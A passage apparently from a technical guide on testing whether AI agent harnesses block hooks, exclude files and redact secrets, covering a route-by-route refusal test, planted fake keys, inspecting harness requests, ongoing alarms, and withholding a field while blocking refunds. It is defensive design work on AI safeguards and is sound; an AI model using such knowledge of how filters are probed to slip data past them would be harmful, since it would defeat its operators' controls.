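| Second route | Try to read the file with the file reader, text search, a shell command, an MCP tool and a symbolic link | Every route refuses |

Anthropic suggests a test of this kind for hooks. The developer sets `onFailure` to `block`, leaves the hook's script missing and asks Claude to run `ls`, a harmless command that lists files. Claude Code should refuse to run the command.

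GitHub suggests testing an exclusion by opening the excluded file, attaching it to Copilot Chat and typing `explain this file`. This tests the exclusion in chat but not in agent mode. Rule changes can take up to 30 minutes to reach an open editor, so a tester should reload the editor first.

The planted value has to resemble real sensitive data. Edge Delta invites users to paste a fake key into a chat and see whether the agent receives it. But its filter deliberately lets through example values such as `changeme` and ignores card numbers with a wrong check digit, so a tester who used one of these would think a working filter was broken.

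Inspecting the request that the harness sends is more reliable than asking the model what it received, as in the Cursor marker probe, because a model may not mention everything it reads. The tester should also put a second marker in a permitted field. If neither marker appears, the tester may have looked in the wrong place. The tester should run the same search on traces, memory and messages to other agents, since some of these record full content by default.

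Defaults and tools change, so passing these tests once isn't enough. The shop could rerun them after each update and send a fake secret through the live filter every few minutes. AWS recommends an alarm for when a filter detects unusually many secrets, but one for unusually few would be just as useful, because a filter that has stopped working detects none.

### When a partial result is enough

Failing open and stopping the agent are not the only options. If the filter for one field breaks, the harness can withhold that field and pass on the rest:

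```json
{
  "order": "4471",
  "status": "delivered",
  "staff_note": { "withheld": true, "reason": "filter_unavailable" }
}
```

Returning a partial result is reasonable if the harness can separate the affected data from the rest, the result shows what is missing, and the agent can still do something useful. The refund agent can tell the customer that the parcel has arrived, but it shouldn't issue a refund, because the missing note might record an earlier payment. The harness should refuse `refund_order` while the note is unavailable, since the model might ignore the warning.

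A partial result would also suit Edge Delta. If redaction failed, the harness would withhold the raw log lines, where most of the secrets are. The agent could still receive the time of each error, the name of the affected service and the number of failed requests, as long as these come from separate fields with fixed formats. It could often narrow down the cause from these fields, and an engineer could read the relevant log lines and decide whether to release any.
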